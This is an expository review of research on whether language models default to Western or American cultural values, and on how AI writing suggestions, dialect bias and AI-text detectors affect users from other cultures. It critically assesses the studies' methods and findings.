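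Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, set the pattern for this work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about religion, family and politics since the 1980s, and from the Pew Research Center's global surveys. Their method has three steps:

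1. Give the model a question and record the probability it assigns to each answer.
2. Work out what share of people in each country chose each answer.
3. Score how similar the two sets of numbers are, and average the scores over all the questions.

The similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P is the model's set of probabilities, Q is the country's and M is the average of the two, then

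distance = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

The distance is 0 when the model and the country answer identically and 1 when they have no answer in common. Suppose a model puts 90% on "yes" and 10% on "no". A country that splits 60–40 would get a similarity of 0.70, and one that splits 20–80 would get 0.37.

By default, the answers of the one Anthropic model tested were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. The similarity to some South American countries is another reason to be careful with the low Latin American scores from the volunteer study. Most of the model's training text was in English, and the people whose feedback shaped it were mainly North Americans.

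The model's answers matched Americans' most closely, but they weren't typical of Americans. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the survey, 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose that answer.

Two shorter questionnaires are now common. One is a set of ten World Values Survey indicators, including happiness, trust in other people, national pride, and views on God and abortion (*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, 2026). Researchers combine these into a position on the Inglehart–Welzel map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with survival and security to "self-expression", which covers tolerance, gender equality and political participation. The other questionnaire, by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, has 24 questions, many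 about work, and produces six scores, including individualism and acceptance of hierarchy.

### What newer models answer by default

*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) gave Hofstede's questionnaire to eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and compared their answers with the scores of six countries. Distance was the sum of the differences on all six dimensions. With no country in the prompt, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. DeepSeek V3.1, from a Chinese company, was the nearest at 52 points, followed by GPT-5 at 87. But Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were close to Iran, at 68 and 89 points, and Mistral Large was not close to any of the six countries.

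"Closest to the United States" here means closer than to China, France, India, Iran or Japan. The test can't show whether Canada or Sweden would have been closer still. France was the only other Western country tested, and its result doesn't support the idea of a general Western default. Summed over the eight models, the distance to France was 1,310 points, more than the distance to India (1,276) or Iran (about 1,130). Only the United States (1,028) was closer than Iran.

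Whose judgments GPT-4 matches also depends on the test. Its moral judgments matched those of English-speaking volunteers about as well as those of any other group, but on Hofstede's questionnaire it came close to every one of the six countries except the United States.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested more recent models from four companies: Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They asked each model to estimate how a population would split across the answers to the ten World Values Survey questions, repeated this ten times, and plotted the averages on the Inglehart–Welzel map beside the real positions of 40 countries. On this map, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre.

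When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' real positions. A model that always gave the world average would be about 0.40 units away. The models' default answers therefore differ from the world average, although we can't tell from these distances alone in which direction they lean.

### Asking a model to answer for another country

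Naming a country in the prompt, known as cultural prompting, changes most models' answers. In the test by Daryani and colleagues, it cut the average error to between 0.15 and 0.24 units, with Gemini having the smallest error and Qwen the largest. The models distinguished countries well and mostly didn't place them all near one another.

Three of the four models still placed countries too far toward self-expression values, the end of the axis where the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe usually appear, compared with what their people report. This error was largest for Qwen (0.12 units) and absent for Gemini. On the traditional-secular axis, Qwen placed countries too far toward the secular end, and the others placed them slightly too far toward the traditional one. The average error was smallest for Iran (0.09) and largest for Thailand (0.40), and four of the five countries with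 the largest errors were in East and South-East Asia.

The models' picture of a country was also out of date. Averaged over countries, each model's answers best matched a survey from 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one, and naming the year in the prompt hardly helped. In six countries, including India and Japan, values had moved one way and then back. By the study's criteria, the four models reproduced this reversal in four of the 24 model-country pairs. A chatbot may describe a society as it was some years ago, or as if its values had kept moving in one direction.

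These tests ask models to estimate what a whole country thinks, which users rarely want. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared this with more ordinary ways of mentioning a country, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of language and country, from Arabic in Egypt to English in Kenya. The table shows how far each kind of prompt moved the models' answers towards those of the matching survey respondents, compared with asking the plain question in English. Negative numbers mean the answers moved away.

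| Model | Local language only | "I am from Egypt" | "Answer as if you are from Egypt" | "How would someone from Egypt answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The models' initial answers differed from people's answers by 0.31 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking GPT-5.4 for a forecast closed about 20% of its gap, while telling it where the user came from closed about 2%. Even the forecasts look poor next to the map results, partly because of the scoring. Wedgwood and colleagues compared one answer from the model with the spread of answers in a population, and a single answer can never match a divided population.

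Switching languages did little to change how closely the answers matched those of the language's speakers, and often made the match slightly worse. Durmus and colleagues found the same in 2023 with Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Someone who writes to a chatbot in Arabic will therefore get good Arabic, but probably not answers closer to those of Arabic speakers.

Forecasts improved most for Arab countries, India and China, especially on religion. They improved least for Britain, Canada and the United States, where Qwen's forecasts moved away from people's answers. Wedgwood and colleagues explain that these countries need a smaller and more selective adjustment, which fits the idea that the default is already close to them. Trust in institutions remained difficult to forecast. GPT-5.4 overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the unusually high trust reported in China.

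Cultural prompting can also produce stereotypes. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, it assigned a 73.9% probability to "morally unacceptable" and cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. About 31% of Russians actually gave that answer, the same share as in the United States.

When Luther and Brown told the eight models to answer as French people, every one of them ended up closer to the United States than to France, by 72 points on average, and the total distance to France grew. Luther and Brown take this as a sign that American culture dominates the models' picture of the West. The word "French" may also move a model towards a general idea of a Western democracy, with little respect for bosses and rules, which doesn't describe French workplaces very well.

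### Do Chinese-built models have Chinese values?

DeepSeek's models are evidence against the idea that a model's values come from the place where its makers work. In Luther and Brown's test without cultural prompts, these Chinese models' answers were on average more than 40 points per dimension from China's scores, but less than 20 from those of the United States. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) used the same questionnaire and also found DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 close to the United States, and not close to China even when the prompt was in Chinese or told them to answer as Chinese people. GPT-5 behaved similarly. The older American models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 adapted to China better than either Chinese model.

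*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) likewise concludes that American values persist in Chinese models. An earlier study found Chinese models collectivist and American ones individualist, but the paper explains that this evidence is weak because the study's only human comparison group was 30 Chinese university students, whom it used as a stand-in for Westerners.

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) tested models with statements from debates instead of survey questions. It found that Alibaba's Qwen came close to Hofstede's scores for China on all dimensions, while DeepSeek often resembled the American models. One explanation the paper offers is that DeepSeek's developers had a more international audience in mind.

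In *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025) report a much neater result, with GPT-4 matching American values and Baidu's ERNIE Bot matching Chinese ones. Their evidence is hard to rely on because they asked each model each question only once, and their methods section identifies the Chinese model only as a leading one, "e.g." ERNIE Bot or Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen.

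A chatbot's moral judgments can also vary with the language of the prompt. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared DeepSeek with four Western models on moral dilemmas. In Mandarin, DeepSeek was stricter than the others about dilemmas involving institutions (an average acceptability of 2.36 against 2.84) but more lenient about personal ones (2.12 against 1.79). In English, it was only a little stricter about institutions. Generally Chinese values should not produce so much variation by topic and language. The paper suggests that rules about sensitive content in DeepSeek's Mandarin training are a likelier cause. The leniency about personal dilemmas largely disappeared in a second experiment.

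So a developer's nationality is a poor guide to a model's answers. Luther and Brown conclude that training data matters instead. This is plausible, since much of the available text is English, but they didn't examine any training data. Building a model for one region doesn't reliably make it match people there either. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais, a small model for Arabic, and its forecasts for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco moved away from people's answers, while those of all four large international models moved closer.

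### The case against these measurements

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that much of this research measures the effects of questionnaire design rather than the model's views. They tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 survey questions. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an answer's text instead of its number, often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). A claim that a model "is closest to the United States" could therefore depend on the format of the questions.

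They also tested the models indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models chose between the versions. The models' choices changed depending on whether they had to give reasons and whether the prompt cast them as a hiring manager or a career coach.

Mazeika and colleagues forced GPT-4o to choose between saving people in different countries, and reported that it valued Chinese lives above American ones. Khan and colleagues had the model compare every pair from the same 11 countries twice, once without a neutral option and once with one. It again favoured some countries when it had to choose, but answered "No preference" every time when that option was available.

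Cultural prompting, which asks a model to answer as someone from a particular country, also matched people's answers poorly. Across 15 countries, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. With prompts optimised by a program, the ratio was still 1.9. A ratio above 1 means that, on average, people from another country would be a better guide to a country's opinions than a model answering as someone from that country.

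That last result probably exaggerates the problem. A country's score on a question is an average over thousands of people, so it can be 2.4, but a model that picks one option has to answer 2 or 3. Country averages also lie closer together than individuals' answers do, so almost any individual would look like an outlier among them. Daryani and colleagues avoided this by asking for percentages, and the newer models they tested came much closer to the real countries. They also cite work in which rewording the prompt barely changed answers of this kind, with correlations above 0.96. Khan and colleagues themselves write that cultural alignment may be stable in particular circumstances, and that they haven't shown such tests to be fundamentally invalid.

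A model can also seem to share a country's values by accident. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries lay close together, near the middle of almost every scale. A model that avoids strong answers will seem to match any country with middling scores. This could explain why Llama 3.1 appeared to have Iranian values, an unexpected result given its training.

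Survey comparisons also treat countries as cultures. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, found that 36% of 57 papers on culture and language technology from 2022 to 2024 did so. National averages hide disagreements. Among the 2023 volunteers, for example, men on average called "Telling a woman what to do" okay and women called it bad, so a model that matched the average of the two would match neither group.

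Matching an average can also mean losing unusual views. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared book reviews by people with reviews by language models. Some models covered most of the perspectives that people expressed, but rare perspectives still appeared too seldom, even when the models wrote each review as a different invented persona.

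Zhou and colleagues also object that systems which collect statements about groups of people mainly collect stereotypes. If many web pages mention that Midwesterners say "pop" for fizzy drinks, models trained on those pages learn what people say about Midwesterners, which may or may not be how Midwesterners talk. The model's explanation of Russian morals would be a good example. However, models also learn from text that Russians wrote about other things, so the argument doesn't cover everything models can learn.

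The datasets used in these comparisons also have problems. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 hand-picked cultural benchmarks and described six recurring faults. They found four of them in Social Chemistry: it draws on Reddit, uses a few annotators to represent a group, reduces moral judgment to a survey scale, and treats the most common answer as the right one. If they are right, a group's low correlation with Social Chemistry may show only that its members are unlike Reddit users, which is weak evidence of what they would think of a chatbot.

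### Which versions of the "Western default" claim survive?

Chatbots do not always express Western values by default. On Hofstede's questionnaire, the models were closer to Iran than to France, and in the volunteer study, both Social Chemistry and GPT-4 matched East Asians' judgments better than Western Europeans'.

A test that didn't use survey questions also gave mixed results. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash complete sentences such as "Death is like..." for five concepts, either for a named country or with no country specified, generating 20 metaphors each time. For each concept, they measured whether the metaphors generated without a country were closer in meaning to the American ones or to those for Japan, China, India or Brazil. They were closer to the American metaphors in six of the 20 comparisons and to another country's in two (Japan's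 for success and Brazil's for freedom). The other 12 comparisons showed no significant difference.

Chang and colleagues call this Western defaultism, though they accept that it isn't consistent across concepts. Even the six American results may have another cause. When the prompt named India, 17 of the 20 metaphors for death described a clay pot that breaks and releases the air inside. Such a specific image will be far from almost any default, so the gap could come from the model's stereotype of India as much as from an American idea of death. The study covers one model, and all its metaphors were in English.

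The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that models' default answers are not neutral and are closer to those of the United States than to those of other countries more often than chance would explain. Durmus and colleagues found this with one set of surveys, and Luther and Brown found it for most of the models they tested with a different questionnaire. Changes in format add noise, but they don't obviously explain why the results would so often favour the same country. This tendency has exceptions, and the evidence comes mostly from multiple-choice questions, where answers may differ from the advice a chatbot gives in a long conversation.

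The leading models of 2026 can represent non-Western views. When asked what people in Egypt or India think, they give answers that are clearly closer to the survey results, though the answers include some stereotypes and lag several years behind. A developer who knows this can add a line to the prompt to elicit these views.

Most users won't ask a chatbot to predict what people in their country would say. They will write in their own language and perhaps mention where they live, and neither changes the answers much. This is the version of the claim that matters most for imposition, and it is well supported. But it isn't obvious that models should behave differently. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether an answer should change because a user says "I am from Egypt". A student in Cairo who asks whether women should have the same right to a job as men may not want the average Egyptian's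 answer, and could reasonably object if a chatbot assumed that she did.

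## What happens to users whose language or norms differ from the default?

A student in Cairo can disregard a chatbot's view of women and work more easily than a suggestion that appears in grey inside her own half-written sentence, where she can accept it with one key press. Gmail and Google Docs make such suggestions, and the Chrome and Edge browsers switch them on by default. She usually can't give instructions to the model behind them, so she can't tell it where she lives or how people write there.

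### Writing with suggestions from GPT-4o

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) measured how AI suggestions affect people's writing. Through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, they recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in one country since birth. Everyone wrote four texts of at least 50 words in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, got suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which received the topic but not the writer's country.

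| | Indians without AI | Indians with AI | Americans without AI | Americans with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 | 36 | 29 | 29 |
| Average time per text | 278 s | 180 s | 232 s | 161 s |
| Share of text from suggestions | – | 53% | – | 42% |
| Share of suggestions accepted | – | 25% | – | 19% |

In Agarwal and colleagues' study, Indians saved 99 seconds per text (35%) and Americans 71 seconds (30%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that Americans gained more efficiency, but this advantage appears only when they divide each writer's speed in words per second by the number of suggestions the writer accepted. That speed includes the words people typed themselves, so a fast typist who accepts one suggestion gets a high score even if the suggestion saved no time.

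The paper also reports that Indians had to modify suggestions in 63.5% of texts, compared with 59.4% for Americans. To test the difference, the researchers drew 100 random samples from their data and treated them as 100 independent measurements, which can make almost any gap look significant. The percentages varied by four or five points from sample to sample, so the four-point gap could easily be chance.

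The evidence that the texts became more alike is better. The researchers turned each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic. Average similarity rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, where 1 is the maximum. To find out who had moved, they compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who had none, and then the reverse. Similarity rose by 0.22 standard deviations in the first comparison and 0.12 in the second. Both groups moved towards the other, and Indians seem to have moved further, but the paper doesn't test whether 0.22 and 0.12 differ by more than chance. (Its tests also count thousands of pairs of texts as independent, though they come from 118 people.)

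Agarwal and colleagues then trained a simple program to guess a writer's country from the embedding. It was right for 90.6% of texts written without AI and 83.5% of texts written with it. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% without AI to 60% with it, where always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. The email result is the most informative because a request for leave contains few festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country, but it rests on only 118 emails.

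One measurable change in the Indian texts was a more varied vocabulary. Indians repeated words more than Americans did when writing without AI, but the difference disappeared when both groups used it. Many teachers would call the added variety an improvement, but the paper has no evidence on whether the writers would agree. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, since errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

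The researchers also read the texts. Indians who wrote about the festival of Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Texts written with AI more often used general phrases about family gatherings, gifts and happiness. With AI, descriptions of biryani, a rice dish, lost details such as the Malabar style of cooking and gained words like "rich" and "aromatic". These are selected examples and do not show how often such changes occurred.

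People's choice of topics changed less than the AI's suggestions might lead one to expect. GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi first as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite festival. Three Indians with AI chose sushi, and none without it did. Three of 24 Indians without AI chose Christmas, as did 5 of 36 with it, almost the same share. Indian public figures fell from 54% of choices without AI to 44% with it, a difference of a few people.

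Researchers call this kind of convergence homogenisation. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) points out that help from a model may improve each person's writing while reducing the variety across people, so the loss can be invisible to each writer. The effect on these 36 Indians was measured in texts written in one sitting, and it is unknown whether they wrote differently the next day.

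The participants were free to reject the suggestions, and they mostly did. They accepted 12.3% of the 12,015 suggestions they saw and dismissed most of the others within half a second by continuing to type. Even so, the accepted suggestions made up about half of the Indian participants' text.

### Japanese and American emails

The Indian participants were mostly writing in a second language, which may have made them more willing to accept suggestions. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) avoided this complication by having 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write in their own languages, and also tested influence in both directions. It cites *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) as again finding that Indians accept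 more suggestions than Americans.

Each participant wrote three emails to a boss, one asking a favour, one disagreeing and one refusing a task. They wrote the first without help. For the other two, they could click a button to get a complete draft, then edit or ignore it. One draft was direct and the other was indirect and apologetic. The indirect request for leave, for example, ends with an apology for "this selfish request". A bilingual coder then counted signs of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies and softened requests, per 100 words.

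Without AI, the Japanese emails had significantly more signs of indirectness than the American ones. With a direct AI draft, the Japanese count fell by 3.70 per 100 words and the American count by 0.53. With an indirect draft, the American count rose by 4.90 and the Japanese count by 0.23. Sakai and colleagues conclude that a draft has more influence when it clashes with the writer's culture, and that this can happen to Americans too.

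The second conclusion is sound, but the first follows almost automatically from how much of the draft participants kept. On average, between 87% and 95% of the text in their finished emails came from the draft. Anyone who sends a draft nearly unchanged will "shift" further if the draft is further from how they normally write. One of the paper's regressions shows the same pattern. For every extra sign of indirectness in a writer's unaided email, the change was smaller by 0.93, so only about 0.07 of that sign carried over into the assisted email. Some of that loss would happen without a draft, because people's style varies from one email to the next, but the study has no second unaided email to measure how much.

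The Japanese and American participants differed more in their willingness to use the drafts than in how they edited them. Among the Japanese participants, 97% asked for a draft both times, compared with 64% of the Americans. Some who declined said they wanted to sound genuine or didn't trust AI with delicate matters. The researchers excluded everyone who hadn't asked for both drafts, so the American results cover only people willing to use them.

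For each scenario, the researchers also chose the drafts that contrasted most from six written by GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The direct request for leave came from an English prompt, and they translated it for the Japanese participants. A Japanese employee would normally prompt in Japanese, and drafts from Japanese prompts averaged 10.5 signs of indirectness per 100 words, compared with 7.8 for drafts from English prompts. Changing the language hardly moved chatbots' answers to survey questions towards local opinion, but it does seem to change how indirectly they write. The effect on Japanese emails in ordinary use is therefore probably smaller than in the experiment. Nobody sent the emails, and the study ended after one session.

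### The same words in another dialect

People also encounter language technology when a model assesses something they wrote. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether a writer's dialect alone changes the assessment. They adapted the matched-guise technique, in which sociolinguists play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners what the speakers are like. Their prompts never mention race. For example, a model is given either "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" or "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and has to predict what sort of person would say it. The first version is in African American English, which Deas and colleagues call African American Language.

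The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports tests of 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and lists the adjectives that each model linked most strongly to African American English. For GPT-4 they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The adjectives for the dialect were more negative on average than those Americans gave for African Americans in any of a series of studies going back to 1933.

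The models matched texts to 84 jobs. They linked African American English least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, which require a degree, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, along with singer and comedian. The average score, the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, was −0.046, so a typical job was only about 4 or 5% less likely to be matched with the African American English text. The difference in the kind of job is therefore more worrying than the average difference.

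To test criminal justice decisions, Hofmann and colleagues had the models judge hypothetical defendants from a single statement. The models were more likely to convict when the statement was in African American English, and in first-degree murder cases they chose the death penalty significantly more often for these defendants. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against non-standard spelling and grammar could explain the results.

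*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini. The models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When shown one tweet at a time, all three rated the standard version as more articulate, by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, but the gap for determination was below 0.2.

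When the models were given both versions together, most gaps grew, with DeepSeek-V3's rising by 52% on average. This matters because employers who use a model to rank applicants will often have it compare them directly. The result is less general than the paper's title implies, since other versions of Llama didn't consistently show larger gaps in the direct comparison unless the prompt named the dialects.

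The tweets are imperfect test material because real users wrote the African American English versions, while paid annotators wrote the standard ones as translations. People probably write more carefully when they are paid than when they tweet, so a model may rate the translations as more articulate partly because of that care. The checks with error-filled text make it unlikely that this fully explains the older models' results.

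Similar prejudice appears in German. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, paired 350 Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with standard German versions. Ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, assigned adjectives to the two writers in one task and made decisions about them in another, such as which writer should visit a careers stall for psychiatrists and which a stall for farmworkers. All ten models showed significant bias in the first task and reproduced it in the second. Germans tend to stereotype dialect speakers as less educated but friendly. In the adjective task, the models also portrayed dialect writers as less educated, but as unfriendly.

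These prompts offered no neutral answer, which may exaggerate the bias. Leaving out a neutral answer had that effect when Khan and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between countries. An employer's software may not offer a neutral answer either.

Both newer studies found that naming a dialect in the prompt can increase the bias. Both present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models became more positive when the prompt named the group. But Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, African Americans, while the newer studies named a way of writing. Developers have worked hard to train models not to insult racial groups, and may have paid less attention to people who write in a dialect such as Bavarian.

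Researchers have measured the prejudice in these models but only inferred its effect on people. The studies did not observe anyone over time, and no one in them lost a job or went to prison. Bui and colleagues cite evidence that German dialect speakers earn less and do worse in hiring, but that reflects how people, rather than models, treat them. Most applicants write cover letters in the standard variety, which would hide their dialect from a model. But some employers use software to analyse applicants' social media posts, where people write more freely. If such software ranked an applicant lower for using dialect, the applicant would have no way of knowing why, and could avoid the lower ranking only by writing differently everywhere.

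These tests included none of the leading models of late 2026. But dialect prejudice persisted through several generations of models and the training meant to make them fair, so it would be rash to assume it has gone.

### Mistaken for a machine

Software can also misjudge people for writing a standard language too plainly. Schools and universities use AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a person or a model wrote a text. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese online forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders, all written by people. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, but very few of the American ones. The seven detectors unanimously mislabelled about a fifth of the TOEFL essays.

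The likely reason is that many detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Models tend to write predictable text, and so do people with a limited vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the TOEFL essays, the share flagged fell to 12%. Students could therefore use AI to avoid being suspected of it, which gives second-language writers one more reason to adopt a chatbot's style.

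The sample was small, and the comparison was loose because the two groups differed in age and wrote on different topics. In a larger study, *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment*, Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) found the opposite. They built their own detectors for essays from the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate schools, and these detectors were almost always right and showed no bias against non-native speakers. But the researchers had trained them on essays from the same exam, which a university that buys a general-purpose detector usually can't do.

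Together, the two studies suggest that the bias depends on how a detector is built. They date from the first two years of ChatGPT, and both detectors and chatbots have changed since, so the 61% figure may no longer hold. Both studies measured errors on collections of essays, and neither examined how many students have been accused because of such errors or how the accusations harmed them.

### The work of making AI usable

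Most people whom a system serves badly don't get a verdict from it. They get a poor answer and have to do something about it. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, use that term for the extra work that falls on users when an AI system doesn't fit their language, culture or circumstances. They surveyed 411 people who use AI, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria, and asked what challenges or concerns they had with it. They sorted the answers of 385 people into four types:

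| Type of problem | Share reporting it | Examples from the list of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | 51.9% | Misunderstands my accent or language, lacks cultural awareness |
| Infrastructure | 43.1% | Needs a stronger internet signal, loads slowly |
| Reliability | 33.8% | Gives wrong answers, doesn't list its sources |
| Interaction | 14.0% | I struggle with prompting |

The most common individual complaints were a need for a stronger signal (29.2%) and misunderstandings of accent or language (29.0%). Infrastructure problems were more common in Kenya than in Nigeria (47.0% vs. 33.9%), as were problems with prompting (17.4% vs. 6.1%).

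Oyemike and colleagues stress that every one of the 385 had at least one type of problem, but that is because they left out the 26 people who had ticked only a privacy concern or "other". The survey also has no comparison group. Users in Ohio get wrong answers and missing sources too, and some would say they struggle with prompting. The language and connection problems are easier to attribute to systems designed for somewhere else.

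The only kind of extra work the survey measured was checking answers against other sources, which 84.6% of respondents said they did, most often with Google. People who reported reliability problems were more likely to check than those who didn't (91.5% against 80.8%). The other three types of problem made no significant difference. If anything, people with connection problems checked slightly less, perhaps because checking also needs a connection.

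People who reported more types of problem consulted more sources, from an average of 1.48 for one type to 3.50 for all four. But only six people reported all four, and the correlation was weak (0.147). Checking a chatbot's answers is also sensible, so frequent checking is not purely a burden.

The paper also describes work by users that it didn't count, such as rephrasing a question or avoiding a dialect to be understood. It cites research in India in which people switched languages, simplified their questions or gave up on a feature. These burdens may matter most for imposed standards, because the user ends up adapting to the system. The survey doesn't record how often they occur or how much time they take.

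The respondents were mostly young and well educated, and 79% used AI every day. Oyemike and colleagues reasonably suspect that older people and those with worse internet connections have a harder time. The survey was advertised to users, so it probably missed people who had tried AI and given it up. Respondents reported on their own behaviour only once, so the survey can't show whether the burden shrinks as people gain experience or as models improve.

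### Effects that would take years

Many of the larger claims about language technology concern its effect on whole cultures over time. Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, states that "AI is flattening culture", and compares this to softmax, a function that language models use to turn scores into probabilities, favouring the most likely options. The paper is an argument about how to evaluate models and contains no data on users. For the effect on people's writing, it cites the experiment with Indians and Americans, which followed each participant through only four short texts.

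Agarwal and colleagues go further than their data. They describe a feedback loop in which Indians accept American-sounding suggestions, the results go online, and developers train the next model on them. They also suggest that people who constantly see suggestions from one culture may come to think in its terms or feel that their own is inferior. Sakai and colleagues propose that people who receive blunter emails will gradually change their idea of what is polite. The experiments they cite, in which opinionated writing assistants changed the opinions people expressed, give some support for the first step. None of these studies demonstrates the later steps.

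In 2026, Japanese and American employees writing without help still differed clearly in how they addressed a boss, although most had probably had access to chatbots for years. This is weak evidence against a rapid flattening of such differences. But there is no matching set of emails from 2021, so the gap could have narrowed unnoticed.

A study that could settle this would follow the same people for several years and regularly collect writing they had done without AI. If their unaided emails drifted towards the style of the AI drafts, the tools would have changed the writers as well as the texts. The study would also need a comparison group of people who don't use such tools, and they may soon be hard to find in an office. For dialect prejudice, researchers would need employers' records of how a model ranked real applicants and which of them were then hired. The studies described here contain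 neither kind of evidence, and none observed any one person for longer than a single session.

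## When does unequal treatment count as harm?

Following writers for several years would show whether AI suggestions changed them, but not whether the change harmed them. Two people could accept every measurement and still disagree about that, because they mean different things by "harm". Four cases, adapted from studies of language technology, help to show how the main definitions differ:

- A website holds back a prayer for suffering Muslims because the word "Muslims" raises its toxicity score.
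- A quality filter drops a rural student's newspaper article from a pretraining corpus.
- Nobody has built any working technology for a language.
- A writing assistant nudges an Indian writer towards American phrasing.

### Lost resources and unfair portrayals

NLP researchers often distinguish between allocational and representational harms, a distinction that *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) takes from earlier work. An allocational harm arises when an automated system unfairly distributes resources (such as credit) or opportunities (such as jobs) among social groups. A representational harm arises when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist.

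A system causes allocational harm when it leads to people not getting something, and representational harm when it portrays them badly, whether or not they lose anything else. Blodgett and colleagues argue that bad portrayals are harmful in their own right. Beliefs about a way of speaking often turn into beliefs about its speakers, which help justify treating those speakers as inferior.

"Language (Technology) is Power" reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in NLP and found that many didn't explain what was harmful about it. Allocational harm was among the motives in 30 papers, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Another 23 gave a vague motive or none. About one paper in six named both an immediate harm, such as stereotyping, and a more distant one, usually that software might reject someone's CV. Many of these used the distant harm to justify the research without measuring it.

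Blodgett and colleagues discuss six papers which found that systems handled African American English worse than other English. Four reported only the gap in performance. The two on toxicity detectors also explained what might follow: readers may come to think worse of the dialect, websites may remove more of its speakers' posts, and speakers may have to change how they write. Each of these is a separate, testable claim, and a toxicity score alone doesn't establish any of them.

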